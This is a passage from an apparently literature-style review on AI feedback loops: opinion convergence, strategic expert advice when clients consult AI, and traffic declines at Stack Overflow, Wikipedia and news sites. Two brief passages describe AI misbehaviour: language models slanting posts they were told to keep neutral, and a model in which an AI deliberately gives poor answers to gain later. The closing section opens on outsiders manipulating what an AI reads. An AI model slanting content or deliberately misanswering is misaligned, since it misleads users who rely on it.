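Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, which repeatedly consulted another copy that summarised their views. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The feedback may not be the only reason, since copies of one model could also end up agreeing because they share a bias. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* that connected language models drift toward an opinion that depends on the model and the topic. Adding this drift to standard equations cut the error in estimates of the models' average opinion by up to 88%.

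Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of real conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward after each of the three model updates they could test, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety moved downward after updates, but only two of the changes were statistically significant.

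This is weak evidence for lock-in. An update can change what people use a chatbot for, and the topics they raise don't show what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why variety dropped.

People may also be hard to persuade on issues where they already have a view. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants debated a chatbot and barely changed their opinions, while the chatbot moved substantially toward theirs. In the puzzle experiment, by contrast, people who asked the assistant usually followed its wrong answers. The loop should therefore be strongest on questions where people have little information and defer to the AI.

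An AI can also influence opinions without being asked for advice. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models improve or draft social media posts on contested topics and told them to preserve the original meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies mostly shifted them in similar ways, so switching models would do little to avoid the effect.

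To see how small shifts add up, suppose everyone starts with an opinion of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In each round, people give a weight of 0.2 to their original opinion and 0.8 to the posts they read. An AI edits every post, moving it a tenth of the way toward an opinion of 0.8. A single edit changes a post from 0.5 to 0.53, but readers then write posts that are already closer to 0.8, and the AI edits those too. The average opinion settles at 0.586, a shift nearly three times as large as the first edit. If the AI edited only half the posts, the average would settle at 0.55.

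This happens without retraining, because the feedback occurs as people read one another. It also requires an AI with a leaning of its own, which Acemoglu and colleagues' model doesn't include. Their AI only averages people's beliefs, so it can give someone's evidence too much weight but can't introduce an opinion that nobody held.

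## How human experts change their advice when clients also ask an AI

In the models so far, people who give an opinion say what they believe. A human expert whose client also asks an AI may have reasons to say something else. If he thinks the AI's answer is wrong, he may exaggerate his own view to offset it, or repeat the AI's answer to look competent. Either way, his advice becomes less useful for checking the AI.

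### Leaning against the AI's answer

An expert can often predict what a popular AI will tell his clients by asking it the same question, but he usually doesn't know whether a particular client has asked it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) work out what the expert should recommend in this situation.

Suppose a financial adviser wants a client to save £500 a month for retirement. He knows the AI's answer is £300, and he thinks there is a 50% chance she will ask it. Her own first guess is also £500, and she gives his advice the same weight as that guess. If she asks the AI, she gives its answer as much weight as his advice and her guess combined.

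| He recommends | She saves, if she hasn't asked the AI | She saves, if she has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £500 | £500 | £400 |
| £580 | £540 | £420 |
| £900 | £700 | £500 |

The expert would like to recommend £500 to a client who hasn't asked an AI and £900 to one who has, but he has to pick one figure without knowing which she is. His average squared miss is smallest at £580. This is much closer to £500 than to £900 because a client who hasn't asked an AI gives his advice twice as much weight, so the same error in his recommendation shifts her decision twice as far.

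In general, let r be the adviser's target, s the AI's answer, m the client's first guess and p the chance that she asks the AI. A is the precision she attributes to the adviser, relative to her first guess. The relative trust t is the weight she gives the AI divided by the combined weight of the adviser and her first guess. His best recommendation is then

r + (r − m)/A + D × (r − s), where D = (1 + 1/A) × pt/((1 − p)(1 + t)² + p).

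The second term corrects for her first guess and is zero in the example. The third is the shift away from the AI. The average squared miss that remains is

p(1 − p)t²/((1 − p)(1 + t)² + p) × (r − s)².

With p = 0.5, t = 1 and A = 1, he shifts his figure by 0.4 of the £200 gap between his target and the AI's answer, or £80. The remaining loss is 0.1 of the squared gap, equivalent to a typical miss of £63. If he had said £500, the typical miss would have been £71, so exaggerating helps him only a little.

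The expert shifts his advice most when the client trusts the AI moderately. If she gives the AI little weight, he has little to offset. If she gives it nearly all the weight, his advice won't move her much once she has asked the AI, and if she hasn't asked it, a large exaggeration would only mislead her. With p = 0.5 and A = 1, the shift is 0.09 of the gap at a relative trust of 0.1, peaks at 0.41 when trust is about 1.4, and falls to 0.16 when trust is 10.

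All of the remaining loss comes from the expert not knowing whether his client has asked the AI. The loss is zero if clients never or always consult the AI, because he can choose exactly the right figure. At a relative trust of 1, it is greatest when two clients in three consult the AI. In this model, he would gain more by asking the client whether she has used an AI than by choosing his figure cleverly, as long as she answered honestly.

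The client who never asked the AI saves £540, so the AI's answer also affects people who don't use it, and pushes them in the opposite direction from those who do. If £500 is right, both groups now save the wrong amount. If the AI was right and the adviser wrong, his exaggeration moves both groups further from the right amount. The formulas are the same in both cases, because r is the amount the adviser wants, which may be the right amount or the one that suits his firm.

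Advisers will shift less than this if exaggerating could harm them, for example because a regulator could ask them to justify the figure. They can also offset only the part of the AI's answer they can predict, so if its answers vary from user to user, that variation adds an error they can't remove.

### How clients combined the two sources

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment with 69 people as part of a university course. Participants forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a city grant. They then saw figures labelled as coming from the city's own AI, which stood in for the adviser, or from a personal AI. The researchers had fixed these figures in advance. When participants saw both figures, they gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to the city's AI and 0.28 to the personal AI. These weights give a relative trust of 0.39 and, with a 50%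 chance of consultation, the formula gives a shift of about a quarter of the gap.

In some rounds, participants had to type a code to see the personal AI's figure. They saw it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Twenty people never saw it and three always did. An adviser who knows his clients' habits would therefore be less uncertain about whether a client has seen the figure than the average rate of use suggests.

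The researchers then made the city's AI err by exactly as much as the personal AI, but in the opposite direction. The average error of the final forecasts was 24.9, compared with 30.3 when the city's AI made no such adjustment, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The test was also easier than an adviser's real problem, because the researchers knew the right answers and the personal AI's figure was always visible. It gives some evidence about how clients use advice, but it didn't measure whether advisers exaggerate.

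### Clients who see through the exaggeration

The client in this model takes £580 as the adviser's honest estimate. If she knew that he had added £80, she would subtract it, and he would then have a reason to add more. Economists' standard theory of what happens when clients reason this way is called cheap talk, because the adviser loses nothing directly by saying one thing rather than another and the client can't verify what he says.

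Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an expert whose interests differ from the client's can credibly convey only coarse information, in effect which range the truth lies in. The ranges have to be wide enough that if he named the next one up, she would go further than he wants.

*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) gives an example in which having evidence of her own makes a client worse off. In the example, the right share of her savings to invest in the stock market is none, half or all, with equal probability. Her adviser knows which it is, but he likes risk more than she does and always wants her to exceed the right share by a third of her savings. She wants to get as close to the right share as she can.

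Without an AI, the expert tells the client when the right share to invest is zero. If he claimed otherwise, she would conclude only that the right share was half or all and would invest three quarters, which is further from the one third he wants than zero is. When the right share is half or all, he doesn't reveal which. Her average squared error is 0.042.

Now she also asks an AI that is right 70% of the time and whose mistakes are always near misses, so it never confuses none with all. Suppose the right share is none and the adviser lies. The AI has probably told her "none". If she believes the adviser that this is wrong, she concludes that the right share must be half, because the AI never says "none" when the truth is all. She then invests half, which is close to what he wanted. The lie is safe for him because the AI's answer keeps her from investing everything. She knows this, so she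 stops believing him and has only the AI to rely on.

The kind of mistakes an AI makes matters as much as how often it makes them. Suppose a different AI is also right 70% of the time, but its wrong answers are equally likely to be either of the other two options. If the adviser lies and this AI has told the client "none", she dismisses the AI's answer as a random mistake and invests three quarters. That is more than the adviser wants her to invest, so he tells the truth.

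| | What the adviser reveals | Client's average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | Whether the right share is none | 0.042 |
| AI that makes near misses | Nothing | 0.071 |
| AI that makes random mistakes | Whether the right share is none | 0.027 |

*Can More Information Facilitate Communication?* (Ishida and Shimizu, 2012) shows that an expert can be more truthful when the client has evidence of the second kind, which is either exactly right or pure noise, than when she has none. If the expert lies, his advice conflicts with her evidence. She then distrusts that evidence and follows the lie further than he would like. In the savings example the effect is tiny. The adviser is truthful if he wants her to invest up to 0.380 too much, compared with 0.375 without the AI. In the paper's own model, where the truth can be any point on a line, the effect can determine whether the expert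 says anything useful.

An AI whose forecasts are usually slightly off resembles the first case, and one that occasionally makes up an answer resembles the second. The theory therefore implies, oddly, that wild errors may do less harm to a client's relationship with her adviser than small ones.

Most papers in this literature find that informed clients get less from experts. In Lai (2014), *Expert advice for amateurs*, the client knows only whether the truth lies above or below some threshold. She responds less to the expert's advice, so he slants it more, and for some clients the harm from this extra slant outweighs the value of what they know. Moreno de Barreda notes that clients in Lai's model still gain on average from being informed, but in her own more general model they can lose on average. In her model, an expert with any bias also conveys nothing once the client's evidence is precise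 enough.

These models mostly assume that the expert can't see the client's evidence, but he can often look up what a shared AI would tell her. In the savings example, this doesn't help the client, because the adviser still reveals nothing even if he sees the near-miss AI's answer before he speaks. Ying Chen (2012) likewise found in *Value of public information in sender–receiver games* that better public information doesn't always help a client, because the expert may respond by revealing less.

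### When the client knows nearly as much as the expert

The conflict of interest can be very small if the client has only two options. Suppose a patient must choose between surgery and physiotherapy, which are equally likely to be the better treatment. Her surgeon's judgment is right 80% of the time. The surgeon slightly favours surgery and the patient slightly favours physiotherapy, but each cares only a tenth as much about this preference as about choosing the better treatment. Without an AI, the surgeon gives his honest opinion and the patient follows it.

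*Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver* (Ishida and Shimizu, 2009) analyses what happens when such a client gets evidence of her own. In this example, honest advice breaks down once her AI is right more than 76.6% of the time. Above that level, she chooses physiotherapy whenever the AI favours it, whatever the surgeon says, so his opinion can make a difference only when the AI favours surgery. If his own judgment then favours physiotherapy, the two pieces of evidence nearly cancel out, and he gives up almost nothing by recommending surgery anyway. He therefore always recommends surgery, and she can't learn anything from his advice.

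If the AI is right 78% of the time, she now chooses correctly 78% of the time, compared with 80% when she had only the surgeon. An AI that is right more than 80% of the time leaves her better off. As with advice that discourages research, the AI can displace the human source while still being less accurate than that source. The closer the AI's accuracy is to the surgeon's, the smaller the conflict of interest needed to make the surgeon's advice worthless.

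A client who tells an expert what the AI said may not be believed. Chen (2009) showed that a client who speaks first cannot credibly reveal what she knows because she, like the expert, has reasons to misstate it. Showing the expert the chat on her phone is better evidence than her word, although she can still choose which chats to show.

Better outside information is less likely to hurt clients when experts are penalized for dishonesty. In the models in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), it can leave a client worse off when experts have to pay to disclose facts she can verify, but not when they are penalized for hiding or falsifying information. Malpractice law and professional licensing impose such penalties, which is a reason to expect less damage in medicine than in unregulated advice.

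Real clients are probably neither as trusting as the saver at the start nor as shrewd as cheap talk theory assumes. In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) tested a case in between, in which people could disclose what they knew or stay silent, and the recipients only partly understood what silence meant. When a public signal made the senders look good, they disclosed less and relied on the signal instead. This could leave the recipients less informed than they would have been without it. The loss was greatest when the signal was moderately accurate, which was enough to change the recipients' beliefs but not enough to replace the information the senders withheld.

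### Agreeing to look competent

Experts also care about what clients think of their ability, and the AI gives clients a new way to judge it. Suppose a doctor has to say which of two equally likely illnesses a patient has. The patient thinks the doctor is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right 50% of the time. The doctor doesn't know which he is. The patient has already asked an AI that is right 80% of the time.

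If the patient takes the doctor's diagnosis as honest, she will put the chance that he is good at 60% if he agrees with the AI and 34% if he disagrees. A doctor who cared only about her opinion of him would therefore always agree. This is true even if the AI is right only 60% of the time and the doctor is right 70% of the time on average. The patient would then think she has a second opinion when the doctor has only repeated the AI's.

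Feedback helps if the doctor knows more than the AI. If the patient later finds out what she had, the doctor does best to give whichever diagnosis is more likely to be right. When he and the AI disagree, he therefore gives his own diagnosis if the AI is right 60% of the time, but the AI's if it is right 80% of the time. In the second case he is trying to give the correct diagnosis, but the patient still never learns of his own evidence.

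Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, say that such slanting toward what the client already believes is a common theme in economic models of reputation. They also cite models in which experts instead exaggerate their differences from the accepted view. This can happen when experts know how good they are. If only able experts have evidence strong enough to contradict the AI, disagreement becomes a sign of ability, so weaker experts have a reason to disagree too. Experts who charge a fee have a further reason to disagree, since clients can get the AI's answer without them.

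Their own November 2026 paper suggests that the way clients choose between experts can make the experts honest. In their model, a client chooses between an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing, both of whom want to be chosen. Say she is selling a house and knows its value only roughly. If just one valuation fits what she knows, she picks that valuer. If both fit, she favours the more extreme one. A moderate figure is more likely to fit what she knows, which makes it a safer guess for the quack, but favouring the extreme figure cancels this advantage. The expert then does best by telling the truth. If she instead tossed a coin when both fit, both valuers would have a reason to move their valuations toward the middle.

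The result also holds when both speakers know something but one knows more. It applies less well to a client comparing her doctor with an AI, because the two speakers in the theoretical model compete for her choice, and a chatbot with millions of users does not adjust its answer to outdo one doctor.

How much credit an expert gets may also depend on whether others can see him using AI. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) cites Reif and colleagues, who found in 2025 that people see workers who use AI as more replaceable, and Almog, who found that people use AI less when their reliance on it is more visible in cases where it disagrees with them. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) argues that concern for their image could lead people to use AI more or less, even with no money or career at stake.

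### A better forecast and less candid colleagues

Giving people the same information can also reduce what they tell each other when reputation plays no part. In a theoretical paper, *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams*, Sinchaisri and Wang (2026) study two colleagues who want different things, such as two regional managers. Each manager knows whether local conditions call for expansion or contraction, and how strongly he personally wants to respond. An AI gives both managers the same forecast of how large a response the company needs. They then report to each other and act, and each wants his action to be close to the other's.

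A manager moves only part of the way toward what she thinks her colleague wants, so a colleague with moderate wishes may overstate them to get the response he wants. If the forecast implies a small response, overstating would move her too far, so he is honest. In the paper's numerical example, managers stop reporting truthfully how strongly they want to respond once the expected response is above 1.2, on a scale where personal preferences add or subtract 1. They still report their local conditions truthfully.

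The company can do better by making the AI less precise. Whenever the right response is between about 1.10 and 1.30, the AI gives the managers only that range. The average is then 1.2, just low enough to keep them candid. The benefit seems modest, since full disclosure achieved most of the possible gains in the cases Sinchaisri and Wang compared where managers and company agreed on the direction. It disappears if coordinating matters much more than it does in the example, because the company then prefers that the managers not accommodate each other's personal wishes. In some other cases, an early forecast would stop people from reporting even the facts. Releasing it after they have reported keeps them honest.

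### Doctors whose patients had asked a chatbot

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, that randomly offered some patients a chatbot to consult before their appointments in June 2025 and compared treatment across 17,676 visits. The chatbot usually added warnings when it mentioned medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 94.5% of the cases where it mentioned them.

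Doctors' treatment decisions shifted in the direction of the chatbot's advice. The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share that included tests rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it, so the estimated effects on actual users are larger, with a 27-point fall in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in tests. The changes were concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input.

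This doesn't rule out leaning against the AI, though it looks like the opposite. In the retirement example, the client who asked the AI also ended up closer to its answer, even though the adviser had exaggerated the other way. Prescriptions also depend on what patients ask for and what doctors agree to, so they don't show what the doctors would have advised on their own.

Patients who had no chatbot provide a better test. If doctors had adjusted their own advice to counter the chatbot's without knowing who had used it, these patients should have received more prescriptions from doctors whose other patients had access than from doctors whose patients did not. Chen, Li and colleagues found no difference. But fewer than one in ten of the exposed doctors' online bookings involved a patient who used the chatbot. At that rate, and with the trust levels from the retirement example, Liu and Sinchaisri's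 formula gives a shift of less than a twentieth of the gap, which the experiment could easily have missed.

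## How other sources lose readers, income and contributors

A website whose pages supply an AI's answers may lose readers, on whom it depends for most of its income and contributions. News sites earn money from advertisements and subscriptions. Forums and encyclopedias depend on volunteers, who write partly for recognition and who usually started out as readers. If people get their answers from an AI instead of visiting these sites, the sites produce less, and later versions of the AI have less to learn from.

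Unlike in the wine growers' case, this can happen even if nobody puts in less effort. A programmer who fixes a bug with an AI's help may learn as much as before, but the solution stays in a private chat where nobody else can find it.

### When an AI empties a forum

*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) models competition between an AI and a question-and-answer forum. In each round, people choose between the two based on how useful each was in the previous round. The forum becomes more useful as more people use it (a network effect). The AI becomes less useful as its knowledge goes out of date, until its developer pays to retrain it.

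Suppose the forum is worth 1 unit per round to each user if everyone uses it, and nothing if it is empty. A newly trained AI is worth 3 units, and its value halves with each round without retraining. Everyone tries the AI in the first round and then picks whichever option was better last time.

The developer then earns most by never retraining. By the tenth round the AI is worth less than a hundredth of a unit, but anyone who went back to the forum alone would find nobody there, so everyone stays with the AI. However long this continues, each user gets less than 6 units in total. The forum would have given them 1 unit a round, so from the sixth round on their total is lower than if the AI had never existed. As with the shortcut in Braess's road network, each person's switch makes sense for them but makes the forum less useful to everyone else.

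In this model, users are worse off if the AI's average value between two trainings is below what a full forum would have given them. In the example, retraining at least every five rounds would prevent this. Taitler and Ben-Porat derive a general limit on the time between trainings. A regulator could apply it without knowing how many people use the AI, but would need to know how much users value each option.

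The harm also depends on how firmly users stick with the AI. In the paper's main numerical example, people choose partly at random, so some always return to the forum and the developer has to win them back. The developer earns most by training the AI in 7 of 20 rounds, which leaves users with about 30 units, compared with 20 from the forum alone and 12 if the developer trained only once.

Real developers release new AI models every few months and let them search the web, so this kind of neglect is not the most likely problem today. The model also leaves out a more serious problem by assuming that retraining fully restores the AI's value, even if the forum has been empty for years and contains nothing new to learn.

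### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

A later model, from Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI*, makes the AI depend on what people post. A new topic appears, such as a new programming tool, and the AI knows nothing about it. Its accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − e^(−0.3D),

where D is the amount of forum data so far. A round in which everyone uses the forum adds one unit. The forum is worth 0.5 to each user in every round, and an answer from the AI is worth its accuracy.

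| | AI answers from the start | AI is silent for four rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's accuracy in round 5 | 59% | 70% |
| Users who get their answer from the AI in round 5 | 71% | 88% |
| AI's accuracy in round 10 | 70% | 74% |
| Users' total benefit over ten rounds | 5.73 | 6.20 |

Having the AI stay silent at first makes users about 8% better off and raises the developer's revenue by about 5%, because the AI gets good sooner and attracts more people. An AI that answers from the start draws some users away from the forum while it is still worse than the forum, and the questions they ask it add nothing to the public record.

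The model has only one AI, which makes silence look more attractive to a developer than it would be in practice. A rival that answered every question could take the silent AI's users and still train on the same public posts. "Silence" in the paper also includes deliberately poor answers, which would mislead people. An honest AI would tell users that it has too little information and send them to the forum.

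Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, propose that the AI post questions itself. In each round it offers the forum some questions it handles badly, and the forum decides which to publish. The AI gets expert answers to learn from and the forum gets interesting questions, without any payment. But the questions that would teach the AI most are often not the ones that attract readers. In simulations with real forum posts and small language models, the AI got 51% to 63% of the learning value, and the forum 58% to 70% of the readership, that each could have had if both had shared all their information.

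### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, has had the steepest documented decline. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two serve programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT is not officially available. The other two are mathematics forums, and the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. In the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to the other sites, and the gap reached 25% by the end of that period. The researchers consider 25% a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too.

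Weekly posts on the site had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, and they fell to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release. PPC Land (2026) gives later counts of new questions from the site's own database, which omits deleted questions.

| Period | New questions |
| --- | --- |
| 2016, the peak year | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
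| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of a faster decline to June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The number of questions on the site fell by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. At that rate, people would have asked about 820,000 questions in 2025, more than seven times the actual number, so the earlier decline explains only a small part of the collapse. But AI may not have replaced every missing question directly. Programmers had long complained of hostile moderation, which gave them a reason to leave once they had an alternative, and answering is less rewarding on a forum where fewer people ask.

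The questions that remain are harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI to classify 54,600 questions posted between 2020 and 2025, focusing mainly on the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Rarer topics gained share from topics with many earlier posts for an AI to learn from.

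Some people still bring their hard problems to other people, as these percentages are often taken to show, but far fewer do than before. If the whole site changed in the same proportions, advanced questions fell from about 17,000 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025, and basic questions fell from about 37,000 to 220. Easy questions also matter to a forum's survival because, as a researcher told Knowledge at Wharton, they bring in its traffic.

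The site's most useful contributors have changed their habits too. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed users through the first year after ChatGPT's release. Those who had mainly answered questions, about 2% of the total, posted fewer answers than expected from the earlier trend, but askers accepted a larger share of them. They asked as many questions as before, but more often about new topics. Users who had mainly asked questions began to answer more. Their answers became more like ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them.

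*Coding Alone?*, a study of GitHub, where programmers share and review code, gives little sign that they have moved this exchange elsewhere, though some of it may have moved. It found that a developer's output on GitHub has become less closely tied to their participation in public discussion and review.

### Wikipedia

The first estimates for Wikipedia were much less clear. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared page views in twelve languages before and after ChatGPT's release and found a statistically significant fall only in Swedish.

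An overall comparison could miss losses on the articles that ChatGPT replaces best. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) therefore had GPT-3.5 write a version of each of 2,206 popular, recently created articles, then compared articles that closely resembled the AI's version with articles that did not. Among articles up to six months old, the similar ones lost about 29,000 views a month relative to the others after ChatGPT's release. They also lost about seven edits a month, but that difference could be due to chance.

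The gap opened because the dissimilar articles gained views and edits, while activity on the similar articles hardly changed. This shows a loss only if the similar articles would have gained as much without ChatGPT. That is plausible, since the two groups had followed similar trends before, but hard to confirm.

A stronger test comes from AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Google made them a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but had not done so in Germany or France by the end of that year. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this delay to compare search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French.

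After AI Overviews launched, average search visits fell by 15.7% for the English articles and by 10.8% for their German versions. Relative to the German versions, visits to the English articles fell by about 5.5% (0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945). The same calculation with the French versions gives 4.8%. About two thirds of the English fall would therefore have happened without AI Overviews.

Five per cent is still about 100 million visits a month. The figure also understates the effect on people who saw the summaries, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and many searches produced no summary. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the study's measure of referrals.

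Those data end in 2024. PPC Land reports that human traffic has more recently fallen by 8% in a year, even though automated programs increased total visits. *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (November 2026), from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, confirms that human readership is falling, mainly because fewer people arrive from search engines. It adds that the size of the fall is hard to determine because the Foundation has changed how it detects automated visits.

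The number of volunteer editors is also falling. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026) reports a continuing decline in active editors across its projects, with especially steep falls in new accounts and in editors of Wikipedias in emerging languages. Two sister projects, for images and structured data, gained some editors. The foundation links the overall decline to AI answers that keep people from reaching the site, but the number of editors was already falling. The search study separated the effect of AI answers from the earlier trend for readers, but no study has yet done this for editors.

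### News sites and search

The best evidence on how AI summaries affect news comes from a randomised experiment. Publishers' traffic records give the largest figures, but they measure something different from the experiment.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension removed AI Overviews from Google's results for a randomly chosen group, without leaving a gap on the page. On searches that triggered a summary, people clicked ordinary results 0.61 times per search when the summary was removed and 0.38 times when it was shown, a fall of 38% (39.8% in the revised estimate). Removing the summaries did not make people less satisfied with their searches. They also tested Google's argument that the remaining clicks are worth more to publishers, and found that visitors did not stay longer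 or leave less quickly.

AI Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches. If the other searches lead to a similar number of clicks, AI Overviews reduce total clicks on ordinary results by about 16%.

Publishers report much larger losses. Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to data from the analytics firm Chartbeat (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). Ziff Davis, a large publisher, reported a fall of about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). AI Overviews probably can't account for all of this, especially as they were already common at the start of the period. The experiment would not capture losses from people asking a chatbot instead of searching, or from changes to how Google ranks news sites.

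The size of the measured fall also depends on the starting date. An earlier set of Chartbeat figures, in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026), shows a fall of 33% in the year to November 2025 but only 21% since May 2023, so part of the one-year loss reversed an earlier gain. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows visits to top American news sites falling from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, but the first month included a presidential election, which may have raised the starting figure.

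Some broader figures show little decline. Traffic from Google to the 40,000 largest websites in the United States fell by 2.5% in 2025, according to Similarweb data in Tobitt (2026), *‘Search isn’t dead, it’s fragmenting’*. Newspapers lost 11%, while world news sites gained 4%. The Daily Mail found that clicks drop sharply when a summary appears, but its total traffic changed little because most of its readers come directly or search for it by name.

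How a site's traffic changes depends heavily on what it publishes. *US publishers see traffic boost for breaking news from Google Discover* (Tobitt, 2026) reports on 15 American news brands between November 2024 and early 2026. Search traffic to their how-to guides, explainers and product reviews fell by 40%. Google traffic to their breaking news doubled, though nearly all of the growth came from Google Discover, a feed that recommends articles on phones. An AI can easily replace an explainer that hasn't changed for two years, but it can't summarise an event until somebody has reported it.

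Reddit, a large group of discussion forums, appears to have gained from AI search. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compared Reddit's ordinary communities with its adult ones. After AI Overviews arrived, daily comments in the ordinary communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of commenters rose by 12.4%, so the growth came from new participants. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest this may be because AI Overviews often link to Reddit, which seldom ranks among the top ordinary search results. AI Overviews often cite Wikipedia too, but Wikipedia already ranked prominently, so it probably had less to gain from the extra links.

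### How sources respond

A site can block crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. A site that does this alone seldom regains readers, because the AI can get the same facts from another site. Agarwal and Sen make this point about publishers that opt out of AI Overviews, because the summary still appears and few people click past it. Blocking is more useful when a site has information that nobody else has, or when most of the good sources on a topic block at once. In that last case, the AI must rely on the sites that remain open, which could include sites run by people who want to influence its answers.

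Publishers also worry that a site missing from Google's summaries may eventually rank lower in its ordinary results. The British competition authority has proposed giving publishers more control over how Google uses their content, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that the European Commission is also scrutinising the summaries.

Paywalls replace some of the lost advertising income with money from readers. They suit publications with loyal subscribers or specialised information, but few people will pay for the occasional recipe or bus timetable. Paywalls also keep new text from AI companies that have not paid for access, so the public pages that AI can learn from for free increasingly come from sources that could not charge for them.

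Licensing lets the AI keep learning from a source that might otherwise close or withdraw. But an AI company has little reason to negotiate with thousands of small publishers, so licensing favours large ones and may narrow the range of sources that survive. Payments are also modest so far. In one quarter, Reddit earned $36 million from licensing and $549 million from advertising, according to PPC Land. In the survey of 280 media leaders that Tobitt cites, 69% expected some licensing income within three years, but most expected it to be minor, and a fifth expected none.

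Licensing content to AI companies can keep a site's owner in business, but it does not give volunteers a reason to answer questions. Stack Overflow signed an agreement with OpenAI in 2024, and Techzine reports that its owners' revenue was growing despite the fall in questions. The company also sells a version of its product to businesses. Fono and colleagues warn that licensing payments may drive some volunteers away if they feel that others are selling their unpaid work. Forums and encyclopedias that publish under free licences also have less to sell, because anyone may already reuse the text. Wikipedia's parent foundation instead sells a dedicated service to companies that use its content in bulk.

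Some publishers want to charge for each visit by a crawler. AI programs made 1 in 50 visits to websites in the second quarter of 2025, up from 1 in 200 a quarter earlier, according to figures from the licensing firm TollBit in Digiday's *Dow Jones, Business Insider and other publishers on AI-driven search* (2026). These visits use a site's servers but bring it no advertising income. A fee per visit would bring income to small sites that can't negotiate a licence, if AI companies paid it rather than using free sites instead. It would reward pages that many users ask about but do little for rarely needed ones, such as a page on an unusual disease. An AI company that kept a copy of a page would also pay only once, however many times it used the page.

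Lawsuits could force AI companies to buy licences or stop using some material. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* that publishers' cases over AI Overviews have stalled, while Google runs licensing pilots and payment tests. Agarwal and Sen think their experiment could matter in copyright cases, where courts may consider whether a new use replaces the original in the market, but the experiment doesn't settle whether the use is legal.

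Other publishers try to get the AI to cite them, for example by writing so that facts are easier to extract. Abu-Fadel found newsrooms experimenting with this but no reliable method. Even a citation brings few readers. Links inside AI Overviews received about 8% of all clicks in the experiment, and ChatGPT supplied 0.02% of referrals to publishers in the Chartbeat data. Clearer pages may help the AI answer correctly, but they also give readers less reason to visit.

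According to Tobitt, many publishers are also shifting from explainers written for search traffic to original reporting and analysis. This makes sense for a newsroom that has lost 40% of the search visits to its explainers. An AI will then have plenty of fresh news to draw on, but the background articles it uses to explain that news will get older.

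## How outsiders manipulate what a trusted AI says

Newsrooms want an AI to cite them, companies want it to recommend their products, and governments want it to repeat their version of events. The company that owns an AI may have reasons to slant its answers, but outsiders can also influence those answers by changing what the AI reads.

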